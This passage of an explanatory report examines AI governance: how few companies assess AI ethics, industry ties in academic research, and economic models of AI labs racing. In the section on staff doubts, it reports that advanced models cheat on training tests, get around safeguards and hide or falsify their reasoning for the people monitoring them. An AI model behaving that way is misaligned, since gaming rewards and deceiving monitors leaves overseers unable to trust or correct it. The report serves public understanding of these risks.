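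| Human rights assessment | 7% |
| Ethical assessment | 5% |
| An outside advisory board on AI ethics | 0.8% |

The 72 percent figure counts companies that do not report any assessments, and the survey warns that this does not prove they conduct none. The figure is easy to misread, and even Fowler, who directs responsible business at the foundation that ran the survey, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that these companies "conduct no" assessments. Some companies may not need an assessment, such as a mining company that uses AI only to sort its email.

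In the table, eight times as many companies report oversight by a board or committee as report an ethical assessment. General secrecy doesn't explain this gap, because secretive companies would keep quiet about both. An assessment takes more time and effort than adding AI to a committee's duties, and it may produce an unwelcome answer. More companies also report assessments of privacy, which the law often requires, than assessments of ethics or human rights.

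Outside checks are rarer still. Only 9 percent of the companies say they have controls against bias, and 2 percent of those, or about five companies out of nearly 3,000, mention a third-party audit.

### Staff doubts about the strongest models

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills, a reporter at the news site Axios, based the article on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

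Their concerns are partly technical. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Developers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them.

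Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared those executives would choose profit over safety.

In the fairness example, the researcher knew how to fix the hiring tool and lacked only the authority to insist on it. Here nobody knows a reliable fix, so more authority would mainly let safety staff hold back a model's release. That would cost a company far more than delaying one product by two months.

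The article does not establish how common these views are. Both companies have thousands of employees, the sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the concerns come from people close to the work, and neither company denied them in the replies Mills quotes.

OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and gave the example of a recent model whose initial training it had delayed for more security work. Delaying training is easier for a company to accept than shelving a finished model that it has already paid for and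 that customers are waiting to buy.

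## Can universities act as an independent check?

Universities can test much of what AI companies sell, but they usually depend on the companies for access to models, and often for money or compute. Many academics who study AI ethics have had financial ties to the industry. There is weaker evidence that such ties affect what academics study, and very little on whether they affect the conclusions of AI papers. Universities also do AI research that could cause harm, and Stanford has tried reviewing such projects before it funds them.

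### What a check needs

A team that wants to check a company's claims needs money, compute, access to the model, skilled people and the freedom to publish. Lacking any one of these can make the check fail. For example, a team that has everything except the freedom to publish can warn the company but not the public.

Companies have far more money for AI research than universities do. According to Chesterman and Loy, the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. The gap has probably widened. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mainly because large technology companies are building data centres.

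Compute matters most for studies that involve training. To find out whether a training method makes models deceptive, for example, a team has to train one model with the method and another without it. Governments have begun to offer shared computers for research, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States, Isambard-AI in Britain and LUMI in Europe. Yet even Stanford gets some of its compute from industry. Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs* page lists grants of Google and Microsoft cloud credit. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions of commercial models, which companies can restrict or withdraw at any time.

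Smaller models lower the cost of research. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, though it has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A university can afford to experiment on a model of that size, but the results may not hold for the largest systems.

Access is a harder problem. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified in 2025, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. The decline in disclosure is more serious than universities' small share, because a university doesn't need to build a model to check it, just as a laboratory that crash-tests cars doesn't need to build them. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic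 and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training.

Outsiders can use 45 of the 95 models only by sending requests to the companies' servers. A researcher can discover that such a model gives women worse career advice than men, but cannot trace the fault to the training data. If the company updates the model the next week, another team may be unable to repeat the result.

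Universities also lose many of the people who could do this work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. American universities may struggle to replace them from abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Companies recruit from the same shrinking pool and can usually pay more.

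Tenure gives professors some protection from their university, but not from legal action by a company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the social media company X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, after it published evidence that hate speech on the platform had increased. AI developers can put similar pressure on researchers by closing their accounts or enforcing terms of use.

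The cost of modern AI makes it hard for academics to study problems that companies neglect, such as AI for rare diseases or for languages with little digital text. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build tools for African languages, has managed to do so by pooling expertise, but Chesterman and Loy consider such networks exceptions.

### How many academics have ties to companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with that of the tobacco industry, which used grants to improve its image and draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The wider measure in the table below counts grants, awards, doctoral funding and any job with one of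 the companies, even an internship, at any time in a professor's career.

| Professors | Number | Had direct company funding | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 known (52%) | 125 of 148 known (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 known (58%) | 75 of 85 known (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 known (58%) | 32 of 33 known (97%) |

The 97 percent figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. The share would be 65 percent if none of them had ties and 98 percent if all of them did, a majority either way. But a professor who spent one summer at Google as a student counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's money. Professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have received direct funding than AI professors in general, so these numbers are no evidence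 that companies singled out their potential critics.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues had refused to believe that funding could influence them. They acknowledge that they cannot prove an intention to distort research. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal documents, and nothing comparable has happened to AI companies. The comparison is a useful guide to what to look for, but not evidence that AI companies behave the same way. Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt research, dismissing a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

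Counting papers instead of careers gives much lower figures. Gnewuch and Ruas examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent acknowledged company funding and 51 percent public or nonprofit funding. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors do not always name every funder.

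Joint authorship is more common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28 percent of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Company staff alone wrote fewer than 3 percent of the papers, so most company research in this field involves outsiders. Bosten and Kleinberg call every paper with a company-affiliated author a conflict of interest, meaning only that the author has an interest that could affect their judgement. They take no position on whether it does.

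### Whether the ties change the research

The most detailed recent evidence comes from social media research, where academics also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looks for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft during the period that each journal's disclosure rules cover.

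Forty-nine percent of the papers had such an author, but only 20 percent mentioned a tie anywhere. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had an author with ties. Of the papers with an academic editor, a third had one with ties, and none of them disclosed this. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team concluded that about 80 percent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. That figure is less certain because the team assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

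Company ties were concentrated in a small group. Of the 1,210 authors, 21 percent had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. The same people tended to publish often in these journals. The field therefore has many independent researchers, but they seldom become its most prominent ones.

Industry ties varied by topic. They were close to the average rate in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, but unusually common in research on misinformation, much of which is about why people share false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer studies that put the responsibility on users. However, the team could not tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to researchers whose interests already suited the companies.

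A company can distort a field just by funding honest researchers whose interests suit it. Suppose that ten honest teams study whether chatbots make people lonely. Five run experiments that last a month, and five follow users for three years. Loneliness may take years to develop, so the short experiments are less likely to detect it. If a company funds only the short experiments, those teams will publish more, win more jobs and train more students. The published evidence will then make chatbots look safer, although nobody has cheated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" in their 2025 paper, and report that something similar happened when companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that heart drugs were safe.

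A company can also make its product look better than it is by applying stricter statistical standards to harms than to benefits. In one study with Meta, people who left Facebook before the 2020 election became slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result was statistically significant by the usual standard, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. This correction is ordinary good practice and does not show that anyone wanted to hide an effect, but an earlier Meta study of the platform's benefits for well-being had used a much looser standard.

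Researchers in other fields have directly compared the conclusions of studies with and without industry funding. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those with no industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. None of the counts of AI papers includes such a comparison. It would be harder in AI research, because a drug trial has a clear favourable result, while a paper that proposes a new measure of fairness may not. The evidence of ties between academics and AI companies is strong. The evidence that these ties are associated with certain topics is moderate and comes from a neighbouring field, and it remains only a reasonable suspicion that they bias the conclusions of AI research.

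### What joint work offers, and on whose terms

Defenders of joint work answer that it gives academics access they could not otherwise get. One example is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants by their similarity to an employer's successful workers. Pymetrics let a team from Northeastern University examine its source code, which outsiders rarely see, but it also paid the team and set the criteria for the audit.

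The main criterion was an American hiring guideline, under which a test's pass rate for each race or sex should be at least four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If that group's rate is 50 percent, for example, every other group's should be at least 40 percent. The software met this standard. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the company later advertised its product as "independently audited".

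In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticise FAccT for publishing the paper. They doubt that it would have appeared if the software had failed, but nobody outside the project can know that. Their objection to the audit's scope is more convincing. The audit accepted the company's definition of fairness, so it could not show whether that definition was good enough or whether rejected applicants had any way to challenge their scores. The published paper disclosed its funding and the audit's limits. But FAccT reviewed papers anonymously, so its reviewers probably did not know that half of the paper's authors worked for the company. The lead author also sat on the conference's executive committee.

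At least nine members of FAccT's steering committee listed technology companies as their employers, and the conference's 2021 sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as several charities. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) quotes some community members who wanted to limit company researchers' role in running the conference and others who wanted to help them contribute. It is hard to say how much sponsorship influences a conference like this. According to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026), earlier studies of the problem come mainly from medicine and public health, and most are qualitative or concern particular sponsors.

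Universities would lose a great deal by refusing all joint work with companies. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) notes that researchers without enough compute can study some problems only by working with a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of industry influence, also reject complete separation, because joint projects give academics data and help bring their ideas into products.

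A joint project's value as a check depends on the terms of access. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 election, every experiment needed its approval, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an earlier programme, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

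In a more recent project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenagers but barred them from asking what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The outside teams cannot make that comparison. The equivalent for AI would be a study of chatbots and mental health in which the researchers could not see the conversations.

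### How universities review their own AI research

An academic who publishes a new method of face recognition may help a government track dissidents, so universities' work needs checking as well. American universities have review boards for research on human subjects, but under federal rules these boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge". Many boards decline to review an AI project if it has no human subjects. Company research often faces even less scrutiny. Journals have repeatedly published platforms' experiments on users' emotions and voting without requiring the ethical approval they demand from academics.

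Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, add a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first selects proposals on their scientific merit. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then reads the statements, raises further risks and suggests changes. The institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

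One of their examples is an AI system that helps universities keep students from dropping out. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The researchers could respond by recruiting a specialist in inclusive education and checking that the system works equally well for different groups.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29 percent of the smaller ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include affected people in the planning, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a later survey, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

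These are good results for a new procedure, but they rest on what researchers said about their own projects. People who hope for another grant may be polite about the process, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no review. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision. The review also covers only people who apply to the institute for funding, so a professor with a grant from a company could avoid it.

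Stanford HAI has kept the review in place. Its *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) describes lessons from five years of running it. The *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) included the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria, and the *2026 Seed Grants* (2026) again required an ethics and society review alongside the scientific one.

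Conferences can impose a similar duty on researchers who submit papers. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to describe the possible social effects of their work, good and bad. The following year it replaced these impact statements with the checklist it still uses. The requirement covers company researchers as well as academics, which gives it a much wider reach than Stanford's review. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that the requirement comes at the end of a project, when a team has already chosen its data and methods. A company can also avoid it by not submitting the paper.

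Researchers who want a paper accepted or a project funded have little reason to be frank about serious harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a British grant. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents. Stanford's panel partly solves this problem, because people with no stake in a project can name the risks its researchers left out.

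### What would make universities more independent

Academics would have more freedom if their access did not depend on a company's goodwill. The closest existing precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share certain data with approved researchers. A similar law for AI could cover the user logs that Strauss and colleagues want developers to share, as well as records of training data and older versions of models. A public body would have to choose the researchers and check that the data are complete. Otherwise companies could repeat the delays and gaps of Social Science One. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fear that these problems may also occur under the European law.

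A right to data would not protect someone who tests a public chatbot without the company's permission. A law could stop companies from suing or closing the accounts of researchers who test in good faith, protect users' privacy, and report dangerous faults to the company before publishing them. The law would need limits so that it does not protect someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and posts them online. But without some protection, a small university team may drop a legitimate study because it cannot afford a lawsuit.

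Funding reform could start with disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a box that authors tick when they submit a paper. Young and colleagues want a public register of funding for whole laboratories and departments, because students often do not know who pays for their work. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals a conflict of interest, and would rather cut most financial ties. That would remove the conflict, but many researchers would lose money that governments have not offered to replace.

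One compromise is arm's-length funding, in which companies would pay into a common fund and independent scientists would choose the projects. No company could veto a study or see its results early. The scientists would need to control the money in practice. The tobacco industry's research council had distinguished scientific advisers, but lawyers usually decided what to fund. Companies would also have to commit their payments for several years, so that they could not leave after an unwelcome finding.

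Public money can also come with pressure. Chesterman and Loy warn, citing recent American experience, that a government can use research funding to make universities comply with its ideology. A university with support from government, charities and an industry fund is in a better position than one with a single backer, because it can publish work that offends one funder and still pay its staff.

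## Why might companies do too little even when they mean well?

Economists give two reasons why a well-meaning company might do too little safety research. It pays the whole cost of a study but receives only part of the benefit, so it will turn down some studies that are worth doing. It may also lose business to a rival if it slows down to be careful. But customers, courts, staff and owners can sometimes make caution profitable, and some economic models predict that companies will slow down on their own once the danger is great enough.

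### Studies that mostly help other people

Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a study of how AI models deceive their users. The findings would be worth $30 million to society, including $6 million to the company. Society would gain a net $20 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so it would not fund the study. Economists call the $24 million of benefit that goes to others a spillover.

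If two rivals would also gain $6 million each, the three companies could split the cost of the study equally and each come out about $2.7 million ahead. But a company that let the other two pay would get its $6 million for nothing, so each has a reason to wait. A government or charity could also get the study done by contributing a little over $4 million.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) explains that tools for aligning models are especially prone to this problem. One company's use of a tool does not stop another from using it, and rivals can easily copy it after release, so the inventor struggles to profit from it. The inventor could keep the tool secret, but then nobody else's models would become safer.

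AI products can also harm people who neither make nor buy them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If the software is biased, it harms the accused rather than the authority that bought it. Future generations may suffer too, and they cannot sue a company or stop buying from it.

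Spillovers should therefore distort which topics companies research, as well as reduce how much research they do. That would help explain why companies write relatively more about accuracy than universities do, and relatively less about human rights.

### Two labs in a race

Competition can make two labs careless even when both would rather be careful. In a simple example, each lab can be careful, spending time and compute on safety research before each release, or fast, skipping most of that research. The labs compete for 100 units of future profit. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one is fast, it gets 70 and the careful lab gets 30.

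The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if neither lab is fast, 15 percent if one is and 25 percent if both are. A disaster costs each lab its share of the prize and a further 40, whichever lab caused it. The value of each outcome to a lab is:

value = chance of no disaster × share of prize − chance of disaster × 40

| Choices | Calculation | Value to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 40 | 45.5 |
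| Fast against a careful rival | 0.85 × 70 − 0.15 × 40 | 53.5 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 40 | 19.5 |
| Both fast | 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 40 | 27.5 |

If the rival is careful, a lab gets 53.5 by going fast and 45.5 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it gets 27.5 by going fast and 19.5 by being careful. Going fast is worth 8 more in both cases, so both labs go fast. They end up with 27.5 each and a 25 percent chance of disaster, although both would prefer the result if both were careful, which is 45.5 each and a 5 percent chance. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

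The result depends on how much the labs would lose in a disaster. Whatever its rival does, a lab that goes fast raises its expected prize by 12 and the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If each lab stood to lose more than 120 in a disaster, on top of its prize, the added risk would outweigh the gain of 12, and being careful would always be the better choice.

The 40 covers only the lab's own losses. If well-meaning leaders also counted at least another 80 or so of public harm as their own loss, they would choose to be careful even against a fast rival.

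But well-meaning leaders may believe that their caution would not reduce the danger. If they think the chance of disaster is 25 percent whenever the rival goes fast, whatever they do themselves, being careful gives them an expected prize of 22.5 and going fast gives them 37.5, with the same risk. They will then go fast however much they care about the public. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for changing his mind. In remarks that Friedman quotes, Musk said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they would arrive with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

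The value of a lead matters just as much. If the faster lab got 60 of the prize instead of 70, being careful would be in both labs' interest. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They say their paper analyzes pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

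They also ask why drug companies don't all neglect safety, since those companies gain from reaching the market early too. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. All three worked at OpenAI, and in their summary of the paper there, they note that many companies believe they cannot risk putting safety first because a rival may beat them to market.

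### What the formal models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016, built one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety, *s*, is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team settles on:

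s = μ / (e × n)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if the team is happy for anyone to succeed, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe.

The formula balances two effects. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and a win is now less safe. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss.

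When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take no risks. Goodwill between companies therefore matters, as well as concern for the public.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams at the start of the example know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result assumes that each team chooses only once, so it leaves out the possibility that a company might see its rival slow down and then do the same.

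Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that having more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes the outcome more dangerous. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a company will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from investment theory and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

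Shared danger can also make companies restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on the risk of racing:

- racing only: risk below (1 − g)(α − β)
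- racing or a safe pace: risk between the two limits
- a safe pace possible, but not permanent all-out racing: risk above (1 − g)α

Here *α* is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, the firms need to trust each other more than they need different interests. The two-lab example shows this if a single fast lab raises the chance of disaster to 20 percent and each lab loses 100 in a disaster, in addition to the prize. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 42.5 by being careful and 36 by going fast. If its rival goes fast, it gets 4 by being careful and 12.5 by going fast. Each lab does best by copying the other, so a promise that both believe could be enough to keep them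 careful.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good, and finds that too little trust leads both to race until disaster. Secrecy makes that trust harder to maintain. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a time before release, a firm can sometimes build a lead before its rival notices, and a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible. Better monitoring can also do harm at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first. Fast enough monitoring removes this problem.

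Both papers leave out the choice of how much safety research to fund. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes a safe pace easier to sustain, but companies in the model can't affect its rate. The model can therefore explain why a company might wait for safety research to catch up, but it can't show whether the company would pay for that research.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of racing in a scenario with three labs. If the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If they keep racing but each must spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance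 falls only to 53.6 percent.

Slowing down works so well partly because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs time but no dedicated compute. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half of their compute to capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces that result. The figures therefore describe the consequences of a very dangerous race and are not evidence that the real race is that dangerous.

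Researchers disagree about how much one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind. People who fell behind took more risks. Companies have boards, lawyers and investors, which the volunteers lacked, but the finding suggests that the company in second or third place may be the hardest to slow down.

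### Forces that reward caution

In the original two-lab example, going fast was worth 8 percent of the prize to each lab. Anything that made caution worth more than that to them would end the race. Several ordinary market forces could do this, but each only under certain conditions.

Business customers have the most influence when they can see a fault, are harmed by it and can switch to another supplier. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions will notice if the model invents interest rates, and it may pay more for one that does not. If enough buyers behaved like this, the faster lab's share of the prize would fall below about 60 and carelessness would not be worthwhile. But Askell and colleagues point out that customers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is. A bank also has little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other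 people.

Concern for reputation keeps companies careful if carelessness is likely to be exposed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this by giving unsafe teams some chance of exposure, after which nobody adopts their products. In the two-lab example, a chance of about 22 percent would be enough to make both labs careful, even if the careful lab gained none of the customers its rival lost. In reality, some customers usually stay after a scandal, so the chance would have to be higher. Secrecy about unreleased models makes exposure less likely.

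Liability law can make a lab pay for harm to strangers, which customers usually won't do. It is most efficient when it punishes only careless labs. In the example, an extra penalty of 54 on each fast lab after a disaster would make caution the better choice. If both labs had to pay regardless of fault, the extra penalty would need to exceed 80.

A company cannot pay more than it has, so if a disaster would bankrupt it, a larger penalty gives it no further reason to be careful. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Liability therefore gives companies enough reason to prevent harms that a court can trace to them and that they can afford to repair, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, but not the largest catastrophes.

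Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not, with riskier companies paying more. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them, which would also reduce the spillover problem. The scheme needs courts willing to find the responsible company liable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a more hopeful view of ordinary private liability, because smaller disasters and total ones come from the same failures in a model. A well-designed law that deters the smaller ones therefore also makes the worst less likely.

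In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) examined more than 8,700 firms and found 125 sets of responsible AI principles published from 2018 to 2022. A one-unit rise in a firm's job advertisements for AI researchers was associated with 22 percent higher odds of publishing principles. A similar rise in collaboration with universities was associated with 28 percent higher odds, and employing graduates of departments strong in responsible AI research with 19 percent higher odds. Patenting AI inventions had no such association, which supports the idea that scientists' preferences matter, not just a firm's involvement in AI.

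These effects are small in absolute terms. If each set of principles came from a different firm, only about 1.4 percent of firms had any, and 22 percent higher odds would raise that to about 1.7 percent. The principles were also very similar, so a firm could easily copy them to please applicants without changing what it does.

Staff have sometimes influenced expensive decisions, however. In 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles, which it had adopted after employees protested against an earlier military project. Such pressure works when employees are hard to replace, agree with one another, know what their company is doing, and can move to a more careful employer. It may weaken as AI does more of the research.

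Owners can also choose to put safety ahead of profit. According to Anthropic's filing to go public, which Fortune reported on in October 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. Trustees who do not profit from a fast release can give more weight to public harm, the change that made the two labs careful.

A trust is strong enough to restrain a company only if its members learn of the danger in time and are willing to let the company lose money. Even then, it cannot stop rivals from racing. According to the same filing, a company made up of Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything other than the board, and the trust's powers can be changed by amendment. There is no public record of the trust stopping a profitable release, so its strength is unproven.

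Most of these forces work well against visible faults that hurt paying customers but poorly against rare or hidden harms to other people, so they leave the same gaps as the spillover problem.

### What developers say about the race

Leaders of AI companies have themselves described how competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

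In the same month, Amodei set out the risks of powerful AI at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in online notes, he accepts that research on steering models has some commercial benefits, but predicts that the race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own. He thought legislation was the only solution. Quartz was unimpressed, describing the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital."

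In July, AI company staff published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to work with other countries on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances, which is a smaller step than slowing down. By late September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The request fits the race models well, because companies can match each other's restraint only if they can verify it.

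In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. Soon afterwards, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon's departure shows that recruitment is a limited check on companies, because a worried researcher can move to a more careful company only if one exists.

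On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules.

Sam Altman of OpenAI answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis also agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

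### A real trap or a commercial interest?

Companies caught in a real trap would make these statements, but companies might also make them for profit. In the original two-lab example, a rule that made both labs careful would raise the value of each from 27.5 to 45.5, so selfish companies would want that rule as much as public-spirited ones. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about real calls for regulation, which he thinks people need not read solely as public-minded restraint.

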